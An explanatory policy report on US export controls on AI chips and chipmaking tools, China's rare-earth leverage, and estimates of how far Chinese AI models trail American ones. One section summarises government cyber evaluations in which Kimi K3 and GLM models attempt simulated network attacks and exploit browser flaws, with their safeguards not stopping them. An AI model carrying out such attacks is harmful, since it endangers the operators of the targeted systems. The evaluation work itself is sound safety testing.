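Supporters of a ban on servicing chipmaking machines expect it to hurt Chinese production, because the machines need constant upkeep. According to IO+, critics of the bill warn that Chinese chipmakers might respond by taking their machines apart and copying them. The House committee cites a *Financial Times* report from December 2025 that Chinese fabs were already using second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines, well enough to keep making advanced chips. A servicing ban would probably make that production more expensive and less reliable, but there is little reason to expect the ban to stop it.

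The United States has the legal means to act without the Dutch government's consent. But Belfield points out that its export controls rely on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which take part partly because they share American concerns about China. The MATCH Act would make that cooperation compulsory, which could weaken it.

### China's hold on rare earths

China has chokepoints of its own. Manufacturers need some of the 17 rare-earth metals to make the strong magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply of rare earths and refines more than 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also supplies gallium and germanium, which go into semiconductors and defence systems.

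Beijing has used this position repeatedly since the chip controls began:

- In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, soon after the Biden administration had widened its chip controls.
- In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium.
- In October 2025 it added five more and, for the first time, claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long done the same with semiconductors.

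After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea in late October 2025, China suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension only to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China still requires licences for the first seven rare earths and still bans exports of the other minerals to American military users. Case-by-case licences also let Chinese officials see who is buying, so China gets both of Farrell and Newman's effects.

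This leverage has already changed American export policy. In 2025, the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a listed one. Feith told the Senate that the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. A listed Chinese company can therefore still buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not listed.

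China's hold on rare earths should be easier to break than ASML's hold on EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop, but the United States has been slow to try. Congress told defence suppliers in 2018 to stop using certain sensitive Chinese materials, and a ban on Pentagon purchases of Chinese rare-earth magnets takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article in favour of the ban, industry associations were still trying to delay it a month before that date.

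### Do controls push China to replace American technology?

A country that loses access to a product has a strong reason to make its own. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has a commercial interest in opposing the act, but Chinese companies are replacing foreign tools. The House committee cites Chinese press reports that domestic suppliers' share of chipmaking equipment used in China rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, as the authorities pushed chipmakers to buy locally.

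Feith denies that controls are the cause. He notes that China came to lead in solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and drones without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began long before the chip rules. This shows that China would have tried to build its own chip industry anyway, but the controls may still have affected how hard it tried, or how willing Chinese chipmakers were to accept worse domestic tools.

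Selling to China may not keep it dependent either. When the United States agreed to license Nvidia's H200 chip, Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". If Beijing uses imports to keep its AI companies competitive while domestic suppliers improve, sales help fill the gap the controls create.

How quickly substitutes arrive depends on the stage of the supply chain. Chinese designers still need American design software despite state support for domestic alternatives, and Chinese toolmakers still trail in most of the equipment used to make advanced chips. Substitutes may arrive sooner in memory. ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's main memory maker, had not reached mass production of HBM when the House committee reported. But a worldwide shortage of ordinary memory had already led Qualcomm, Dell and HP to start approving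 ChangXin as a supplier, and sales to these American companies could help pay for its expansion.

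## How do chip export controls work, and whom do they cover?

Whether the sale of an AI chip needs a US licence depends on the chip's speed, the country it is going to and where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. Since 19 November 2026 it can also depend on who will rent time on the chip. BIS has revised these tests several times since October 2022, often because chip companies or their customers had found a legal way around them.

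### How BIS measures a chip

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying numbers and adding up the results. To calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP), an exporter takes its top speed in trillions of operations per second, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation, and multiplies that by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip can usually work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so it gets about the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest one is the chip's TPP.

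Nvidia advertises a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for its H100 chip on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes that the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. The export rules do not allow this assumption, which leaves 989.5 trillion:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

The November 2026 rule sets a limit of 12 million TPP, added up across chips, on the computing power that a foreign data centre may supply to Chinese and certain other companies without a licence. In H100s, that is:

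12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

TechCrunch arrived at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

In October 2022, BIS controlled a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on what BIS now calls TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100 was just over the TPP threshold and exactly at the data exchange threshold. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but a slower link. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

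BIS replaced the link-speed test with a limit on performance density in October 2023, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' notes. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A limit on TPP alone would have let a designer split one large processor into several small ones, each under the limit, for the customer to connect. Small, fast chips have a high density, so the new test covers them. A designer can lower the density only by making the chip slower or larger, and a larger chip costs more for the same computing power.

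For data-centre chips, the 2023 limits are:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Strictest category |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Strictest category |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lower category, which sellers could ship to China after notifying BIS |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lower category |

Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed just below the lowest limits. It also made the RTX 4090 D, a gaming card slowed down for China to a TPP of about 4,700.

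| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Sale to China under the 2022 rule | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
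| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence until April 2025 |

TPP also doesn't measure memory speed. When a model writes a reply, the chip repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than calculating speed. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but reads from memory faster, at about 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350. It was therefore good for running models despite being weak for training them.

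### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance on subsidiaries

The October 2022 rules covered chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. K&L Gates' *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls on Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) calls them "a significant sea change" in US policy. BIS cited China's military modernisation as the reason for the rules, and did so again in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, its announcement of the 2023 changes.

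With those changes, BIS also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and to many countries from which dealers might send chips on to China. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries covered before November 2026 at about 40.

The Biden administration tried to cover the rest of the world in its last week. The AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions that depended on three tiers of countries:

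- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could have bought chips with few restrictions.
- China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo would have stayed under a presumption of denial.
- Every other country would have had a quota of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre operators could have gone beyond it, and small orders would not have counted.

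The rule, which also introduced a control on model weights, was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries. But its second-lowest tier included Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and Poland, which consider themselves US partners. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests against the rule from industry and from US partners and allies.

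The Diffusion Rule's unenforced text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which left exporters unsure whether they still needed licences to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains that the rule had moved the older licence requirement for those subsidiaries into its new worldwide requirement, which BIS then stopped enforcing.

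BIS confirmed in guidance issued in June 2026 that the older requirement still applied. For more than a year, exporters had to work out from announcements which parts of a published regulation BIS meant to apply.

### The H20 and H200 sales

The Trump administration also reversed its position on selling chips to China itself. After the administration imposed the licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. In August, President Trump said he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue from H20 sales in China, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down to 15. AMD agreed to the same share for its MI308 chip.

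Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15 percent or more, but the government had not published a regulation requiring it. Sales stayed small because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would receive a 25 percent cut. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and faster memory than either. The case-by-case review that BIS adopted in January 2026 covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s, so the H200 qualifies. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, remains under a presumption of denial.

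An applicant must also meet conditions meant to protect American buyers. According to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the applicant must certify that the sale will not delay existing US orders or take manufacturing capacity away from chips for US customers. The computing power shipped to China may be at most half of what the seller has shipped to US customers in the same product. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go on to China.

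The testing requirement also gives the government a way to collect its 25 percent. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they must enter the United States for testing before they go to China. In January 2026, Trump placed a 25 percent tariff on these imports under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Chips for American data centres are exempt.

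#### Can the government charge for a licence?

ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court used that ban to strike down a harbour tax on exported goods in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* The government's 15 percent share of H20 sales could be challenged on both grounds. The administration could reply that the companies had agreed to pay, but they could not lawfully make the sales without its approval.

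The tariff on the H200 is easier to defend because it falls on imports, and Congress has given the president power over those. However, the chips enter the United States only because the government requires them to pass through on the way to China, so a court might still treat the tariff as an export tax. Somebody would first have to sue, and Nvidia, which has the clearest grounds, would rather pay the tariff than lose the sales.

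#### The case for selling

The administration gave several reasons for allowing the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the income to compete abroad. Lutnick also linked the H20 licences to a trade agreement under which China would supply rare-earth magnets.

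These arguments are stronger for the H20 than for the H200. An old chip can earn money for American companies without adding much to a Chinese developer's ability to train models. The H200 is good enough to train frontier models, so the case for selling it depends much more on whether sales keep Chinese customers from switching to domestic chips. The Treasury gets a quarter of the price, but this has no bearing on whether customers switch and does not make a dangerous sale safer.

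### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could rent them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that they used data centres outside China, including in Southeast Asia. On 16 November, BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, before BIS had considered public comments. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

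BIS's own announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that wording as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. "Super intelligence" in the announcement's title is the term that a presidential order now requires agencies to use for AI.

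#### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million TPP to companies from a restricted country. BIS applies the same headquarters test as for direct sales. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

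Several provisions close off ways around the limit. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one. A licence is also required if a company from elsewhere uses rented chips to train models for a Chinese company. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, even if the operator was not involved in the original import. American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies with computing power above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

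The limit is low compared with that of the Diffusion Rule, which would have let most customers outside the restricted countries buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. It would still be enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, though more slowly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that it trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800s in just under two months. With 758 chips of that speed, the same training would take about five months. A company might also rent just under the limit from each of several unrelated data centres. It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer of a data centre or to all of them combined, because law firms sometimes describe it as applying to a company and sometimes to companies.

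The rule exempts computing power that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS considers this use less of a threat. Katten found that the exemption contradicts BIS's introduction to the rule, which says that data centres serving these systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence. The same chips can train a language model, so somebody has to check that the customer keeps to the permitted use.

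BIS also reinterpreted an older control. It now says that a licence was already required when a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies that violated this requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". WilmerHale questions whether ECRA gives BIS any authority over remote access.

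#### New countries and the United Arab Emirates

Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. When it reviews an application, it looks at how good the country's own export controls are and how well the country cooperates. Shipments to a recipient with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a report every month. BIS can add more countries, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter licensing.

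The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has its own arrangement, which began in July 2026, when BIS moved the country into a group of close allies. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, reported that the change opened the way for licence-free purchases of military equipment, satellites and AI chips. For chips, though, only recipients on an approved list benefit. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) gives the list:

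- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies;
- the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, for 270 days;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

G42 and Core42 will lose their status on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or BIS approves them again. Other private companies in the UAE can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but the National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls that process undefined.

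The July text also had a gap. Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE From Country Group D to Country Group A* points out that the text created a licence-free route only for the lower category of chips, while BIS explained its intentions for the strictest category in the introduction. The new system in the November rule includes a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for approved companies.

| Where the chips are going | Licence needed? | Main exceptions |
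|---|---|---|
| Embargoed countries and Macau, and their companies' subsidiaries anywhere | Yes | None, but BIS reviews H200-class chips for China case by case |
| Other countries that BIS already covered | Yes | BIS presumes approval for most |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes | American-owned recipients, with monthly reports |
| UAE | Yes | Recipients on the approved list |
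| Everywhere else, such as Germany | Only if the data centre supplies more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies | Recommender systems |

#### Foundries and chip designers

The Sophgo case showed how easily a customer can mislead a foundry. In January 2025, BIS therefore told foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. They could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the designer, or if a trustworthy foundry or packager confirmed that the finished chip was below a size limit, such as 30 billion transistors.

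The November rule removes some of these options for designers from China, the other countries of concern and the five new licence countries. The National Law Review (2026) advises foundries to check both where a designer is located and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, because the rule treats them separately. A foundry also needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips anywhere if their designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that this immediately affects designers in countries outside a group of allies and Taiwan. Israel, which has a large chip design industry, is outside that group.

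#### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule deletes the Diffusion Rule's country tiers, its control on model weights and its special status for approved data centres. It keeps the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so a chip from Taiwan remains subject to US law after a manufacturer builds it into a server in another country. The Trump administration has abandoned general quotas but kept its legal reach over most of the same hardware. It restricts access to that hardware for a narrower set of countries and, increasingly, according to who the customer is.

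### How BIS enforces the rules

BIS has few people to check compliance, including about a dozen export control officers abroad. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026 to cover licensing and enforcement for all dual-use goods, not only chips. BIS therefore relies on companies to check their customers, and can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale.

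The November rule puts much more of this work on exporters. They must obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes the exporter knew of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers may need to learn about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask.

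Such checks work best on companies that want to obey the law. A smuggler can set up a new company, name a nominee as its owner and give a false description of the goods. In a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. BIS can act against a company once it becomes suspicious. It blacklisted the cloud company Megaspeed a few days after the November rule took effect, according to Reuters' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

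Location verification would give BIS evidence that does not depend on paperwork. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have it before export. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring it. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a random question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the answer takes.

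A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can make it seem nearer only by copying the key or moving it out of the chip.

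A chip that stops responding may be in China, or it may be broken or switched off, so inspectors would still have to follow up. Buyers may also fear that a chip that reports its location could have other, hidden functions. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied building such functions. It has since developed optional software that lets customers monitor the location of their chips.

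Location checks would help BIS find smuggled chips, but they would not help it detect a Chinese company renting chips over a network from a data centre in Malaysia. For that, BIS would still depend on the data centre's customer records.

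## How much time have chip controls bought?

In 2026, the best Chinese AI models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on who measured and how. Nobody knows how much of that gap comes from chip controls. The controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power. But American developers also have far more money, and Chinese developers have rented chips abroad, used smuggled ones and learned to get more out of each chip.

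### How far behind are Chinese models?

The main estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and from two government bodies that test models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The estimates for hacking are in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

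| Tester | Models tested | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model on each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

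The GLM models come from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch and AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but the two gaps are similar because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. On Epoch's general index, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, slightly more than Qwen 3.6 Plus, a closed model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

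Epoch combines the results of many standard tests, called benchmarks, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. By this lenient test, the average lag was four months. It would be six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score overall. Using the same combined score, Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

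CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. Its statisticians estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question, assuming that the chance of a right answer is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

They then look for the earlier American model with the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and developers could not have trained on two of the nine, so its estimate deserves more trust.

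Developers can train a model to do well on public benchmarks, which makes it look better than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's figure, the gap is nearly eight months instead of four, which is close to CAISI's result for DeepSeek. Private tests may also overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

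The measured lag also depends on how the tester matches models. If a Chinese model scores between two American ones, comparing it with the better one gives a shorter lag than comparing it with the worse one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines, though this can hide sudden jumps.

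AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025. But AISI warns that the result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those two models appeared in April 2026 and brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

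### The Kimi K3 test

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of a July 2026 test, which give an early indication of how much time chip controls have bought. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.

The testers first used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The last stage of an attack is running any code the attacker likes on the target computer. The leading American models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 reached it for none.

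The second test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven.

These results are preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders, and attackers faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, whereas the public versions refuse many such requests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) stresses that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can attack a weakly defended network without human help. A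 criminal who can run Kimi K3 repeatedly may need only one success in ten attempts, so for some purposes the gap in average performance matters less than whether the model can complete an attack at all.

### What does a lag of a few months mean?

Suppose the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every four months. A developer that is *m* months behind can then complete tasks that are shorter by a factor of 2^(*m*/4):

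| Lag | Factor | Longest task, if the leader can do 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 10 hours |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 6 hours |
| 8 months | 4 | 5 hours |

While progress is fast, a short lag can therefore mean a large difference in ability, but it still gives defenders very little time. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch's researchers later used GLM-5.3 to attack six releases of Firefox through flaws whose fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Each working attack cost about $1,000.

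### How much computing power does China have?

The American lead in chips is much larger than the lead in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares are based on where the chips are, not who owns them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned about 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

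Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. Like TPP, this measure ignores memory speed, so it undervalues chips such as the H20.

Chinese chipmakers are not close to filling the gap. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could be around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, because Nvidia's production is growing faster. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that memory supply will limit Huawei's 2026 output to between 250,000 and 300,000 chips of the Ascend 910C class. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus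 2 in Tennessee.

#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the researchers raised the estimate to allow for undetected smuggling. The middle estimate is about a third of all the computing power in China, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power in 2025 at 1.7 million.

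Trade statistics support the view that smuggling is large. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but such gaps can also have legitimate causes, such as goods passing through a third country.

Earlier work shows how uncertain such estimates are. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, instead looked for individual sales in Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought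 at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. This is strong evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, but it does little to establish the total.

#### Rented chips

Researchers know even less about the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, or from about a third of China's domestic stock to more than four times that stock. The upper figure is the most that American cloud companies could have rented out, so the true number is probably well below it. But the range is wide enough to cast doubt on any claim that Chinese developers match American ones with a tenth of the computing power.

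### Have Chinese companies trained models on Chinese chips?

Chinese developers have trained AI models on Chinese chips, but this was rare at least until 2025. CNAS counted only two notable models made entirely in China that had been trained on Chinese chips by then.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that American controls on chipmaking machines make it expensive for China to produce enough chips, and that the software for programming Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. Epoch therefore expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but thinks they can train on Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to.

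A company that says it used Chinese chips may not have done all of its training on them. It may have only run the finished model on Huawei chips, which is much easier than training it on them, or done most of the training on Nvidia chips and only the last stage on Huawei's. Outsiders can seldom check. Even a model trained entirely on Chinese chips would not show that China could make enough of them to train and run many such models.

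### How much do Chinese companies gain by copying?

A developer that trains its model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, saves some of the computing power and research that the original needed. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this. Distillation could shorten the lag without extra chips, and chip controls cannot prevent it.

But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results in the exploit test. A model learns most readily what appears in the answers it copies, and American companies set their public models to refuse many requests for working attacks. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, copying helps a rival most with everyday abilities and least with the ones that American companies guard. That would suit a government that wants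 to keep dangerous capabilities from rivals.

### Do controls slow China down or make it adapt?

Supporters of the controls say that every chip Chinese developers cannot buy sets them back significantly, and that the setback grows as AI depends more on computing power. Critics say that scarcity makes Chinese companies develop their own chips and more efficient methods sooner.

| | If the cost keeps growing | If China adapts | Evidence by November 2026 |
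|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between models | Steady or wider | Narrower | Wider on Epoch AI's general index, from 3 to 4 months; narrower on AISI's hacking tests |
| Chinese chip output | Stays far behind | Catches up | Huawei below 4% of Nvidia |
| Which chips developers want | Foreign ones, even smuggled | Chinese ones | Large-scale smuggling |
| Price of Chinese models | No special advantage | Much cheaper for the same work | Often cheaper, by widely varying amounts |

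The supporters' predictions about chips have so far been more accurate. Companies have paid smugglers for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, which they would not do if Chinese chips were equally good. Chinese toolmakers have gained customers at home, but their machines have not yet made up for those that the United States and its allies withhold.

The critics have a stronger case on methods. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese companies and officials put more weight on efficient models and wide adoption of AI, partly because they lack chips and capital and partly because Beijing prefers this approach. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

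The comparison overstates Chinese efficiency, because Opus was an expensive model and V4 Pro did not get as far through the network. CAISI also compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Prices also reflect how much profit a company wants to make. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, so American developers can make the same savings on far more chips.

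Both views can be partly right, because controls can limit how many chips Chinese companies have while pushing their engineers to use them better. It is also early to judge the effect, since companies keep their chips for years. The companies behind the Chinese models of 2026 could legally buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025. If the controls have a growing effect, much of it would appear only later, and the H200 sales that the Trump administration has approved could offset it.

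#### American satellites after 1999

Critics often cite commercial satellites as an example of controls that helped foreign competitors. In the 1990s, American satellite makers helped China investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress feared that the advice would improve Chinese missiles. From 1999, the State Department licensed satellite exports under the stricter rules for weapons. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, then sold satellites that it advertised as free of American parts, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets without US permission. American companies lost market share. A law signed in January 2013 allowed a change, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's rules in 2014, though the ban on exports to China remained.

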